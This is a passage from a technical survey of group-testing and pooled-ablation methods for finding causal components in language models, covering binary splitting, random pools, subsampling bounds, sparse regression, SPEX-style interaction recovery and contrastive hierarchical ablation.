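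Allowing some risk of failure barely lowers this bound. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026) show in *Group Testing* that with *T* tests, the chance of finding the exact set, averaged over all possible sets, is at most 2<sup>*T*</sup> divided by the number of sets. Allowing a 5% chance of failure therefore lowers the bound by less than a tenth of a test. With ten tests fewer than the bound, the chance of success is below one in a thousand.

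### Halving

Binary splitting comes close to the bound by repeatedly halving a positive pool. Suppose that only item 6 of eight is positive:

1. Test items 1–8. The result is positive.
2. Test items 1–4. The result is negative, so the positive item must be among 5–8.
3. Test items 5 and 6. The result is positive.
4. Test item 5. The result is negative, so item 6 is positive.

This takes four tests instead of eight. To find further positives, the researcher removes item 6 and starts again, stopping when a single test of all the remaining items is negative. Finding each positive among 43,008 coordinates takes up to 17 tests, so finding 100 takes at most 1,701, including the final negative test.

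Many of those tests reveal little because the researcher can predict the result. With 100 positives, for example, a test of half the coordinates will almost certainly include at least one. A test is most informative when both results are equally likely.

Hwang's generalised binary splitting therefore starts with smaller groups. In a simple version that Aldridge and colleagues describe, the researcher divides the items into *k* groups and applies binary splitting to each. In Qwen2-1.5B, a group has about 430 coordinates. Finding each positive takes up to ten tests, and each group needs one more to confirm that no positives remain. The total is at most 1,100 tests, 86 above the counting bound. Hwang's full method exceeds the bound by at most about *k* tests, and later work reduced the excess to about 0.255*k*.

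The savings disappear when positives are common. If at least 36.9% of the items are positive, no adaptive method that guarantees the right answer needs fewer tests in the worst case than testing every item separately. This limit matters for components such as MLP outputs, where faithful circuits can be large.

### Choosing the pools in advance

Binary splitting is adaptive, since each result determines the next pool. A non-adaptive design fixes all the pools beforehand. A graphics processor can run many patched copies of a prompt at once, so a non-adaptive search may finish sooner even if it needs more tests.

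Guaranteeing the right answer with a non-adaptive design takes many more tests, because the pools must work for every possible set of positives. Elimination can't clear a harmless item if every pool containing it also contains a positive. To rule this out for *k* = 100, a design needs at least about 8,800 tests. The standard random construction would need about 196,000 for Qwen2-1.5B, more than the 43,008 needed to test each coordinate separately.

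Allowing a small chance of error makes random pools practical. Suppose each item joins each pool with probability *p* = 1/(*k* + 1), and the researcher crosses off every item that appears in a negative pool. If the pool rule holds, this never removes a positive item. The chance that a particular test removes a particular harmless item is

$$p(1-p)^k = \frac{1}{101}\left(\frac{100}{101}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0037$$

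After about 3,700 tests on Qwen2-1.5B, there is at most a 5% chance that any harmless coordinate remains. A two-round search needs only about 1,850 tests and makes no errors. The first round stops after about 1,650 tests, when about 200 coordinates remain, around 100 of them harmless, and the second round tests each remaining coordinate individually.

| Method, for *k* = 100 | Rounds | Qwen2-1.5B coordinates | Chinchilla neurons, counted at each position |
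|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tests | 1 | 43,008 | 2.7 billion |
| Dorfman's pools | 2 | 4,150 | 1.04 million |
| Binary splitting of the whole set | Many | 1,701 | 3,301 |
| Binary splitting in 100 groups | Many | 1,100 | 2,700 |
| Random pools, 5% risk of a false alarm | 1 | 3,700 | 6,700 |
| Random pools, then individual tests | 2 | 1,850 | 4,900 |
| Counting bound | – | 1,014 | 2,608 |

Better designs exist in theory. Aldridge and colleagues report that, as *N* grows, two rounds are enough to approach the counting bound with a small chance of error, and four are enough to approach it with no errors. One round is enough if *k* grows no faster than about *N*<sup>0.409</sup>. How closely such designs approach the bound for a given *N* is still largely unknown.

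The researcher also has to choose pool sizes without knowing *k*. Overestimating *k* is safe but wastes tests, because the number of tests is roughly proportional to the assumed value. A short adaptive stage can estimate *k* first, using a number of tests that grows only as log log *k*.

Allowing a tenth of the positives to be missed reduces the number of tests by at most about a tenth, and leaving about a tenth of the items untested achieves that reduction. With random pools designed so that half test positive, and for very large *N*, slightly more than *k* log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*k*) tests can identify nearly all the positives, but slightly fewer identify almost none. Binary splitting is less affected by a shortage of tests, because a search that stops early keeps the positives it has already found.

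### Noisy and numerical results

If each test gives the wrong answer with probability ρ, it provides at most 1 − *h*(ρ) bits of information, where

$$h(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

At an error rate of 11%, a test provides half a bit, so the minimum for Qwen2-1.5B doubles to about 2,030 tests. At 40%, it rises to about 35,000.

Patching the same components on the same prompt normally gives the same result, so most of the noise comes from the choice of prompts. One test of a pool is therefore an average over many queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, 535 prompt pairs per pool are enough to estimate 1,100 pool effects to within 0.1, with a 5% chance that any estimate is further off. That is about 590,000 queries in total, compared with 31 million for the equivalent sweep of single coordinates. The calculation assumes fresh prompts for each test and effects between 0 and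 1. A pool whose true effect is within 0.1 of the threshold could still be misclassified.

Turning a measured effect into a yes or no also discards information. If a test instead returned the number of positives in the pool, the best non-adaptive designs would need about

$$\frac{2k\log(N/k)}{\log k}$$

tests for large *N*. With *k* = 100, this gives about 260 tests for Qwen2-1.5B and 740 for Chinchilla.

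Patching returns a real number, such as a change in logit difference. If the effects of separate components add up, the result of test *t* is

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{ti}\,\beta_i + \text{noise}$$

where *x*<sub>*ti*</sub> is 1 if component *i* is in the pool and 0 otherwise, and β<sub>*i*</sub> is its effect. There are fewer equations than unknowns, but most effects are close to zero. Sparse regression looks for a solution with few nonzero effects, for example by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of |β<sub>*i*</sub>|. With suitable random pools, the number of tests grows roughly as *k* log(*N*/*k*).

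An additive model can handle effects with opposite signs. If one component adds 1 logit and another subtracts 1, a pool containing both shows no change, but other pools contain only one of them and show its effect. Interactions are harder to handle. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 118 heads outside the name circuit lowers or raises the logit difference depending on whether the circuit is intact. No sum of fixed effects can reproduce this.

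### When patching breaks the pool rule

Under the pool rule, a patched pool always reaches the threshold if it contains a causal component and never does otherwise. Sovrano and colleagues call the assumption behind the first part monotonicity, and they call the second part separation. If only monotonicity holds, a search can still safely discard pools below the threshold, but the limit on the number of tests no longer applies.

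Cancellation breaks monotonicity because a pool that contains both a name mover and a negative name mover may have little total effect, so binary splitting could discard both. Random pools reduce this danger only if the researcher keeps coordinates despite some negative results. In the one-round design above, each coordinate appears in about 37 pools, and a single negative result removes it from the list. If one other coordinate cancels a causal coordinate's effect, the two have a 31% chance of sharing at least one pool, which could remove the causal coordinate.

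Backups can cause binary splitting to fail in a different way. Suppose that items 2 and 7 of eight back each other up, so that a pool is positive only if it contains both. The full pool tests positive and items 1–4 test negative, so the search moves to items 5–8. Items 5 and 6 test negative, and so does item 7 alone. The search then labels item 8 positive by elimination, without testing it individually. Testing item 8 alone would reveal the false positive, but the search would still have missed items 2 and 7.

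Large pools can break separation even if no component in them matters much individually. Suppose each harmless coordinate in Qwen2-1.5B flips 0.1% of answers, independently of the others. Ablating a group of 430 would then flip about 35% of answers, well above the 20% threshold. Almost every group would test positive, so the tests would provide very little information. In practice, ablating a large pool can do damage even if the circuit stays intact, as it did with the 118 heads outside the name circuit.

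Most of the theory assumes that harmless items do not affect the result, however many are in the pool. Aldridge and colleagues cite examples in which, without this assumption, the number of tests must grow faster than the counting bound.

Smaller pools reduce the problem but require more tests. With at most 50 coordinates per pool, Qwen2-1.5B needs 861 tests to cover every coordinate once and up to 700 more to find 100 positives. This is still far fewer than testing each of the 43,008 coordinates separately. But if pools in Chinchilla could hold only 1,000 candidates, covering all 2.7 billion once would take 2.7 million tests. A fixed limit on pool size makes the number of tests roughly proportional to *N* again.

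### Models with inhibitors and backups

In some versions of group testing, items called inhibitors can prevent a test from detecting a positive item. Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors*, study pools that test positive only if they contain at least one positive item and no inhibitors. In their example, item 1 is positive, item 2 is an inhibitor and item 3 is neither. Items 1 and 2 together test negative, while item 1 tests positive alone or with item 3.

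Their method uses random pools and counts how often each item appears in a positive pool. Inhibitors never appear in one, positive items often do, and harmless items fall in between. If there are no more inhibitors than positives, the number of tests still grows as *k* log *N*. If there are many more, it grows as (*r*²/*k*) log *N*, where *r* is the number of inhibitors. Ignoring constants, ten times as many inhibitors as positives therefore requires 100 times as many tests.

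In a language model, a component may offset some causal components but not others. Ganesan, Jaggi and Saligrama (2015), in *Learning Immune-Defectives Graph through Group Tests*, allow each inhibitor to hide only certain positives and try to recover which inhibitors hide which positives as well. Any method needs at least on the order of (*r* + *k*) log *N* + *rk* tests. The *rk* term is there because each of the *rk* possible links between an inhibitor and a positive may be present or absent. Their two-round method needs on the order of *rk* log *N* tests.

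A component can also change roles. In GPT-2 small, head L11H2 normally lowers the correct name's logit difference but raises it once the name movers are removed. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2018) introduces hybrid items, which can act as either positives or inhibitors, to classify neurons in the brain. It leaves for future work the formal conditions under which an item switches roles.

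Inhibitors are the closest standard model of compensation, but an inhibitor hides a positive item when both are in the pool, whereas a backup hides a main component when the backup is left out of the pool and can still do its job. Backups therefore better fit what the literature calls the complex model, in which a pool tests positive only if it contains every member of some critical set.

Adaptive tests can be very efficient if all the critical sets are pairs. Each possible pair is then an edge between two components, and Aldridge and colleagues report that finding *k* critical edges among *E* possible edges takes *k* log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*k*) tests plus a term proportional to *k*. Qwen2-1.5B has 925 million pairs of coordinates, so finding 100 critical pairs would take about 2,300 tests plus that extra term. Non-adaptive designs can need on the order of *k*² log *N* tests in the worst case,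 even if they allow a small chance of error.

Finding larger sets of redundant components requires larger pools. A random pool containing half of GPT-2 small's heads includes all three name movers and their eight backups only about once in 3,100 tries, and a smaller pool does so even less often. But patching half of a model's heads is likely to damage the behaviour whichever heads they are, so separation requires small pools.

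### Causal group tests in software

*Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) uses group testing to find why software, another complicated system, fails intermittently. Its method, AID, starts with events that occur in every failed run and no successful run, such as a function returning the wrong value. It then reruns the program with a group of these events changed to match successful runs. If the failure stops, the group contains a cause, and AID searches within it.

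AID also uses the order of events. A cause must come before its effect, and a later event that still occurs after the failure has stopped cannot be part of the cause. One run can therefore rule out events that the researcher did not change.

| Program | Candidate events | Causal events | AID interventions | Ordinary group testing, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql, a database connector | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
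| Application using Kafka, a message queue | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Application using the Cosmos DB database | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |

Comparing measured results with a worst case favours AID. Even so, AID used five interventions, which is below the counting bound for ordinary group testing. There are 364 ways to choose three events from 14, so telling them apart takes at least nine yes-or-no tests. AID needed fewer because the order of events ruled out many sets in advance and each run gave more information than a yes or no.

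AID's assumptions rule out some of the difficulties that language models present. It requires a single root cause that leads to the failure through a fixed sequence of events, and it doesn't support alternative causes, which are the equivalent of backups in a language model. It also makes only changes that developers consider free of side effects. It repeats each intervention several times to allow for chance.

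A transformer's layers also provide a causal order, but AID's rule for eliminating later events is hard to apply to transformers. An event in AID either occurs or does not, whereas patching an early component usually changes most later activations at least slightly.

### Why gradients can beat the counting bound

Gradient methods get much more information from each run than AID does. One backward pass through Qwen2-1.5B returns a number for each of the 43,008 coordinates. At 16 bits each, these numbers could hold up to 688,000 bits, while identifying 100 causal coordinates takes only 1,014 bits. The counting bound applies to searches that learn one bit per test, so it does not limit attribution patching.

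Scoring every coordinate on 128 prompts with gradients takes about as much compute as 500 forward passes. Running 1,100 group tests on the same prompts would take about 141,000 queries, nearly 300 times as much compute. The full sweep would take 5.5 million queries.

But the gradients describe how the output responds to small changes in the intact model. A backup's gradient there can be exactly zero, as in the counterexample from Gong and colleagues, so storing it more precisely would not help. Patching the main component and its backup together would have a larger effect than patching the main component alone, so group tests can catch components that gradients miss.

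A gradient ranking can also reduce the number of group tests. If the researcher knew that 90 of the 100 causal coordinates were among the 1,000 with the highest scores, the counting bound would fall from 1,014 tests to about 564, because far fewer sets would be possible. About 132 of those tests would go towards finding the ten causal coordinates outside the top 1,000, which a search would miss if it verified only the top of the ranking.

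## Patching random subsets to estimate effects and bound misses

Group tests can sort components into causal and harmless. If the researcher draws the sets at random in advance, the tests also give an estimate of every component's effect and an upper limit on the size of any effect the search missed. Kramár and colleagues developed both uses in their study of attribution patching.

### Estimating effects from random sets

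Their subsampling method has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt pair at random, and put each component into a set with probability *p*, independently of the others.
2. Patch the whole set in one run and record the effect.
3. Repeat this *m* times.
4. For each component, take the average effect of the sets that contain it and subtract the average effect of the sets that do not.

In symbols, the estimate for component *c* is

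$$\hat I_{SS}(c) = \bar I_{+}(c) - \bar I_{-}(c)$$

Every run counts towards the estimate for every component, because each component is either in the set or out of it.

Suppose a model has four components. Patching A lowers the logit difference by 1.0, patching B lowers it by 0.6, and patching C or D doesn't change it. With *p* = 1/2, all 16 possible sets are equally likely. The table shows the average drop both when the effects add and when patching A and B together lowers the logit difference by an extra 0.8.

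| Sets | Effects add | A and B interact |
|---|---|---|
| Containing A | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Without A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Estimate for A** | **1.0** | **1.4** |
| Containing C | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Without C | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Estimate for C** | **0** | **0** |

B is in half of the sets that contain A and half of the sets that don't, so its own effect cancels out of A's estimate. The interaction occurs only in sets with both components, so half of it ends up in the estimate for A. For interactions between pairs, Kramár and colleagues proved that the average estimate is

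$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat I_{SS}(c)\big] = I(c) + p \sum_{j \ne c} \sigma_{cj}$$

where σ<sub>*cj*</sub> is the interaction between *c* and *j*. With *p* = 0.01, the error in A's estimate would fall from 0.4 to 0.008. They used values of 0.01 and 0.03 because larger ones consistently did worse. Even at 0.01, each run on a seven-token prompt in Pythia-12B patches about 50,000 of the 5 million neuron components, and many weak interactions could add up to a large bias.

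This bias can also be useful. Suppose two components back each other up, so that the metric falls by 1 only when both are patched. Patching them one at a time gives each an effect of 0, while subsampling gives each an average estimate of *p*, which is 0.5 with large sets but only 0.01 with small ones. Small sets are therefore poor at revealing backups, even though they measure single effects accurately.

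If effects add and every run uses the same prompt pair, the standard error of an estimate from *m* runs is the square root of the sum of the other components' squared effects, divided by √*m*. If 38 of the 43,008 coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B each had an effect of 0.2 and the rest had none, about 3,800 runs would give a standard error of 0.02, compared with 43,008 runs to patch each coordinate once. If each of the other coordinates had an effect of 0.01 instead, the same standard error would take about 14,500 runs.

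### Blocks and hierarchies

Kramár and colleagues also tested two methods that keep components in fixed groups. One of them, Blocks, assigns components to blocks at random, patches each block once, and then patches the components one by one, starting with those in the block with the largest effect. It resembles Dorfman's blood-testing scheme, except that it ranks the blocks instead of classifying them as positive or negative.

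A medium block size works best, because small blocks take many runs to cover the model and large blocks contain many harmless components that the researcher has to patch individually. The table shows how many runs it takes on one prompt pair to find 38 strong coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B, assuming the blocks that contain them rank highest.

| Block size | Runs to patch every block | Runs inside strong blocks | Total |
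|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21,504 | up to 76 | 21,580 |
| 20 | 2,151 | up to 760 | 2,911 |
| 250 | 173 | up to 9,500 | 9,673 |

The Hierarchical method avoids choosing one block size by dividing large blocks into smaller ones. At each step, it splits the most promising block into three and patches each part. If only one component among *N* had any effect, finding it with *B* parts per split would take about *B* log<sub>*B*</sub> *N* runs. This number is smallest when *B* is 3, the nearest whole number to *e*, and comes to about 29 runs for the 43,008 coordinates.

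Like binary splitting, both methods can miss effects that cancel within a block. Subsampling is less vulnerable because it groups each component with different components in every run.

All three methods needed fewer runs than patching in random order, but more than attribution patching. If anything, the comparison favored the pooled methods, because Kramár and colleagues picked the set sizes, block sizes and sample counts that needed the fewest runs on their tests, whereas attribution patching has no settings to tune.

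On a set of prompts, Blocks and Hierarchical must patch every block on every prompt pair. Subsampling draws a new pair for each run, so it can average over many prompts without a proportional increase in runs. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest Blocks for a single prompt pair and subsampling for a set of prompts when gradients may be inaccurate and exact patching is too slow. One such case is patching whole layers at every position of a long prompt.

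### Bounding what a screen has missed

Random sets are more valuable as a check on a gradient screen, because verifying a shortlist reveals nothing about the components left off it. Kramár and colleagues put an upper limit on the effects of those components:

1. Run AtP* and set aside the top-ranked components.
2. Patch random subsets of the rest, and record the average and spread of the effects with and without each component.
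3. For each component, test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ.
4. Take the largest p-value from all these tests.
5. Find the lowest θ for which the largest p-value is still below the allowed failure probability α.

The test in step 3 is a one-sided Welch test, a version of the t-test that allows two groups to have different variances. Its statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar I_{+} - \bar I_{-}|}{\sqrt{s_{+}^2/m_{+} + s_{-}^2/m_{-}}}$$

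where *s* is the standard deviation of the effects in each group of sets and *m* is the number of sets in the group. A low p-value means that a component with an effect of θ would rarely produce such a small estimate.

Testing many components normally requires a correction, because each test adds another chance of a false finding. Taking the largest p-value makes the correction unnecessary. The bound is wrong only if some component's true effect exceeds it and every test, including that component's, still gave a low p-value. The chance that this component's test gives a low p-value in error is at most α, and requiring low p-values from all the other tests cannot increase that chance.

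The number of components still affects how low the bound can go. Among millions of harmless components, chance alone will give a few estimates about five standard errors from zero, so θ has to be higher than that.

Kramár and colleagues plotted the bound for all components outside the AtP* top 1,024, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. On a single prompt pair, the bound reflected the largest missed component fairly early in the sampling. On a set of prompts, AtP* had missed no component with a large effect, and the bound kept falling with more samples. In that case, the sampling took far fewer runs than patching 1,024 components on every prompt pair, which would take about 123,000 runs for their 120 name pairs.

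The bound assumes that effects are nearly additive, since the estimates are biased otherwise, and that the effects of the random sets are roughly normally distributed, without much skew. Kramár and colleagues inspected the distributions and found that the second assumption usually held. They suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the measurements instead of assuming a normal distribution, may be more reliable but would take more compute.

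The flip rate in Qwen2-1.5B shows how much the first assumption matters. Suppose a researcher has set aside 100 coordinates and wants 95% confidence that none of the other 42,908 flips 20% of answers. If the true effects of those other coordinates are close to zero, about 27,000 queries with *p* = 0.01 would usually be enough, while the full sweep takes 5.5 million.

But flip rates don't add, because an answer that has already flipped cannot flip again. Each random set contains about 430 coordinates, enough to flip 35% of answers if each flips 0.1%, as before. Adding a coordinate that flips 20% of answers when ablated alone would then raise the total by only 13 percentage points. With 27,000 queries, the test would wrongly rule out such a coordinate about 70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

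Smaller sets make the effects closer to additive. With *p* = 0.001, the same coordinate would flip another 19% of answers. But it would appear in only about 27 of the 27,000 sets, and about one answer would flip among the 27 sets containing a harmless coordinate. Results that are nearly all zeros are far from normally distributed, so the Welch test would be unreliable. A metric such as the logit difference may work better because it can keep changing after the answer has flipped.

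Components that work in series, like the pairs of heads that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, cause a similar problem. Patching them in the same sets makes each look weaker than it is, which could make the bound too low.

### Sparse regression on attention heads

Sparse regression may need fewer sets than subsampling, because it assumes that most effects are zero. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* to find the attention heads behind skills such as solving word problems. They zeroed random sets of heads, with each head in about the same number of sets, and measured the model's accuracy each time. They then fitted the accuracies with the Lasso, a form of sparse regression, treating all interactions between heads as noise.

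The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama 3.1 8B lost when each method's five top-ranked heads were ablated. The greedy search sweeps all 1,024 heads five times, each time selecting the head whose ablation does the most damage.

| Skill | Greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | One sweep (1,024) | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 evaluations) |
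| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100) |

One evaluation of word problems covers 100 questions, so 100 evaluations take 10,000 queries, each generating a full answer. Results also varied between runs, and the average loss on word problems over three random seeds was 40.6 points rather than 48.4.

Finding heads that do a lot of damage is easier than finding all the heads that matter. With 300 evaluations, the method's top two heads for word problems matched the top two from the single sweep only 67% of the time, and its top ten matched only 27%. Bair and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the weak effects of the lower-ranked heads, but that doesn't explain the misses in the top two. Noise in the sweep might explain some of them, since accuracy on 100 questions can easily be off by four or five points.

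The number of heads in each set also matters. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports a first pass with 256 sets of 32 heads and a follow-up with 1,024 sets of eight, meant to reduce the confusion from damaging much of the model at once.

### Recovering interactions with SPEX

A regression on single effects cannot show which components are backups. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) points out that an explanation can fit all single-head measurements and still wrongly predict the effect of changing two heads together.

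Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, recover interactions from ablated sets by using a Fourier transform. Let *m*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if component *i* is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The list of these values is a mask, and any output metric *f* can be written as

$$f(m) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in T} m_i}$$

where *T* runs over every possible set of components. The coefficient *F*(*T*) measures how much the metric depends on the members of *T* jointly.

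For two components that back each other up, let *f* = 1 if at least one is intact and *f* = 0 otherwise. The coefficient of the empty set is 3/4, and the coefficients of each component and of the pair are all −1/4. The average effect of removing component *i*, over all states of the others, is −2*F*({*i*}), which is 1/2 here. Subsampling with *p* = 1/2 estimates the same quantity. The pair's nonzero coefficient also shows that the two components interact.

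With *n* components, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> coefficients. SPEX assumes that only a few are large (sparsity) and that these involve small sets (low degree). It finds them as follows:

1. Choose masks whose structure adds the coefficients together in 256 bins.
2. Shift the masks in a planned way, so that the sign of each coefficient changes according to which components its set contains.
3. Where a bin contains one dominant coefficient, use the pattern of signs to identify its set. This step uses an error-correcting code, which can recover a message even if some of it arrives wrong.
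4. Use the coefficients found so far to separate others that share a bin, and repeat.

SPEX divides the coefficients into bins in three ways and allows for sets of about five items. It uses roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log<sub>2</sub> *n* masks, or 38,000 for 1,000 items. Testing every set of five directly would take about 8 trillion masks.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on parts of the input, such as words, rather than components inside the model. In a film review containing "never fails to impress", methods that score words separately attributed the positive verdict to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the double negative. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effect of new masks up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. But it can fail if the coefficients aren't sparse, and it has no guarantee against misses because Kang and colleagues left the theoretical analysis to future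 work.

### ProxySPEX and its test on attention heads

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) add a third assumption, called hierarchy: if a set of items has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, they took the sets with large coefficients and removed one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting subsets also had large coefficients.

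Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains a collection of small trees to predict the results, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs, but did worse on artificial functions without a hierarchy.

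Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions on US history. Taking three layers (96 heads) at a time, they zeroed 5,000 random subsets of the heads and measured accuracy on 120 questions for each subset. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. At every level of pruning, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by the Lasso or the best of 5,000 random subsets. With only 111 questions, however, each accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points.

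In the fitted models, heads in the first three layers contributed mostly independently. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, and most of them were between heads in the same layer, as Butler, Kang and colleagues later summarised in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026). If this holds for other tasks, methods that assume additive effects should be more reliable in early layers.

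The experiment took 600,000 queries for 96 heads. Ablating each head separately would take 11,520, and ablating every pair would take 547,200. ProxySPEX therefore saved queries only compared with testing triples or larger sets. In general, it uses between 2*n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* and 8*n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* masks, so it always takes more runs than patching each component once. For the coordinates of Qwen2-1.5B, even the lower figure is 1.3 million masks.

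Large groups of backups would also violate the sparsity assumption. Suppose any one of 11 heads is enough to produce a behaviour, an extreme version of the three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small. Removing one head matters only when the other ten are also removed, which happens in one random mask out of 1,024. All 2,047 possible groups of these heads then have coefficients of the same size, 1/2,048, so none of the coefficients is large.

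Bair and colleagues compared their simpler regression with ProxySPEX on word problems. Ablating the top five heads their method found with 300 evaluations reduced accuracy by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 points for the five ProxySPEX found with 500. Their method searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only the 96 in layers 14 to 16, which include the two most important heads. But the 500 evaluations were a tenth of ProxySPEX's original budget, and the comparison did not test whether either method had found the interactions.

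A successor called ProxySHAP calculates interactions from the trees faster and can correct for errors in the fit. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, found that it had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction uses the gaps between the trees' predictions and the model's outputs, and it becomes noisier as the interactions involve more items. For interactions among up to *d* of *n* items, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction only if the number of masks is much larger than *n*<sup>*d*−1</sup>, or if there are fewer than 30 items. For triples among the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the first condition requires well over a million masks.

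## Adaptive halving with contrastive hierarchical ablation

Recovering interactions takes more runs than patching each component once, but finding only the components that are strong on their own can take far fewer, provided their effects are still detectable when a researcher ablates them together with hundreds of others. Sovrano and colleagues use this idea in contrastive hierarchical ablation (CHA), a search that applies binary splitting to one layer at a time.

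Contrastive hierarchical ablation (CHA) is the search stage of MechaRule. MechaRule finds MLP output coordinates that control a behaviour, then learns a readable rule for when each one matters, such as "first operand divisible by 3". Sovrano and colleagues also completed exhaustive sweeps for some of the same tasks, so we can count what CHA missed.

### From flip rates to pruning

The sweep of Qwen2-1.5B covered sums that the model originally got right. MechaRule also runs a separate search on the prompts a model gets wrong, where a flip means that ablation turns a wrong answer right. In both searches, the strength of a group of coordinates *A*, like that of a single coordinate, is the higher of its flip rates on two slices of the prompts:

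$$E(A) = \max\{\delta_+(A),\, \delta_-(A)\}$$

Here δ₊(*A*) is the flip rate on prompts that match a rule, and δ₋(*A*) is the rate on the others. The threshold τ is again 0.2, and a coordinate that reaches it counts as strong.

Using the higher of the two rates helps find coordinates that matter only for certain prompts. Suppose a coordinate flips 30% of answers when the result is between 175 and 200, and none otherwise. Splitting the prompts on that condition gives it a strength of 0.3, while a random split would leave it far below the threshold. With learned rules, MechaRule found 1,486 coordinates whose flips a rule could describe, compared with 242 when Sovrano and colleagues scrambled the labels before learning the rules.

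The search itself has five steps:

1. Ablate all the candidate coordinates in a layer together, on up to 64 prompts from each slice, and count the flips.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the flip rate for each slice, and take the higher of the two bounds.
3. If this bound is below 0.2, discard the whole group.
4. Otherwise, split the group in two and test each part in the same way.
5. When a group has only one coordinate and its bound is still at least 0.2, add that coordinate to the list.

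The candidates come from an EAP-IG shortlist of up to 100,000 entries. In Qwen2-1.5B, the shortlist kept all 43,008 MLP output coordinates.

The upper bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities. For *x* flips in *n* prompts, it is the flip rate *p* that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

Sovrano and colleagues allow a 5% error probability per group, or 2.5% per slice. If a group's true flip rate were 20%, the probability of six or fewer flips in 64 prompts would be 1.8%, and of seven or fewer, 4.2%. CHA can therefore discard a group with at most six flips in each slice, but not one with seven in either.

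Because of the same rule, the final list will include some coordinates whose true rates are below the threshold. A coordinate that flips seven of 64 answers has a measured rate of only 11%, but it stays on the list because its upper bound is 21%. A researcher would need to measure the listed coordinates again on new prompts to remove those below the threshold.

The counts also depend on how the researcher ablates. When Sovrano and colleagues replaced each coordinate with the observed value closest to its average, instead of the average itself, the number of coordinates with rules for arithmetic fell from 135 to 50 in Qwen2-7B, a larger model in the same family. On HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they found no reliable coordinates when they ablated only while the model answered, so they had to ablate while it read the prompt as well.

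### Overtopping

Halving works only if a group that contains a strong coordinate also tests strong. Sovrano and colleagues attribute this to overtopping, in which one or a few coordinates account for most of a group's effect and remain visible at the scale of the group. The condition they need is that, for every group *A* in the splitting tree,

$$\text{if } A \text{ contains some } j \text{ with } E(\{j\}) \ge \tau, \text{ then } E(A) \ge \tau$$

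Effects do not have to add up for this to hold. The table shows three examples from arithmetic in Qwen2-7B.

| Layer and direction | Ablated coordinates | Flip rate, matching slice | Flip rate, other slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, right to wrong | Group of 475 | 99% | 100% |
| | One coordinate from it | 97% | 100% |
| 26, right to wrong | Group of 860 | 85% | 61% |
| | Coordinate C from it | 10% | 46% |
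| | Coordinate D from it | 74% | 57% |
| 12, wrong to right | Group of 237 | 35% | 7% |
| | One coordinate from it | 29% | 7% |

In layer 4, ablating a single coordinate does nearly as much damage as ablating the whole group. In layer 26, the individual flip rates of C and D on the second slice sum to 103%, but ablating the group flips only 61% of the answers, so the two coordinates must flip many of the same answers.

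Statisticians faced the same condition decades earlier, when they used halving to find the important inputs of large computer simulations. Bettonvil (1989), in *Sequential Bifurcation*, assumes that the inputs' effects add up and that the researcher knows the sign of each one. Sanchez, Wan and Lucas (2005), in *A Two-Phase Screening Procedure for Simulation Experiments*, tested halving without that knowledge. When about half the effects were negative, it found no important inputs in 5,800 trials. Positive and negative effects cancelled in the first test, so the search stopped after about 11 runs.

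Sanchez and colleagues fixed this with a short preliminary experiment that estimated the sign of every effect. They then halved the inputs with positive and negative effects separately, and found at least 99.8% of the most important ones. CHA has a similar safeguard, since its first split separates coordinates by the sign of their EAP-IG scores. But CHA tests the whole layer before this split, so the safeguard cannot help if effects cancel in that first test.

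A layer also contains many weak coordinates, whose combined effect is hard to predict. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated 50 groups of 100 MLP neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. For 90% of the groups, the effect on the model's loss had the opposite sign to the sum of the neurons' separate effects. This is only indirect evidence against overtopping, because the typical single-neuron effect was smaller than the measurement error and none of the neurons was known to be strong. It does show that measurements of single neurons can predict a group's effect poorly.

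### The pruning theorem and the number of tests

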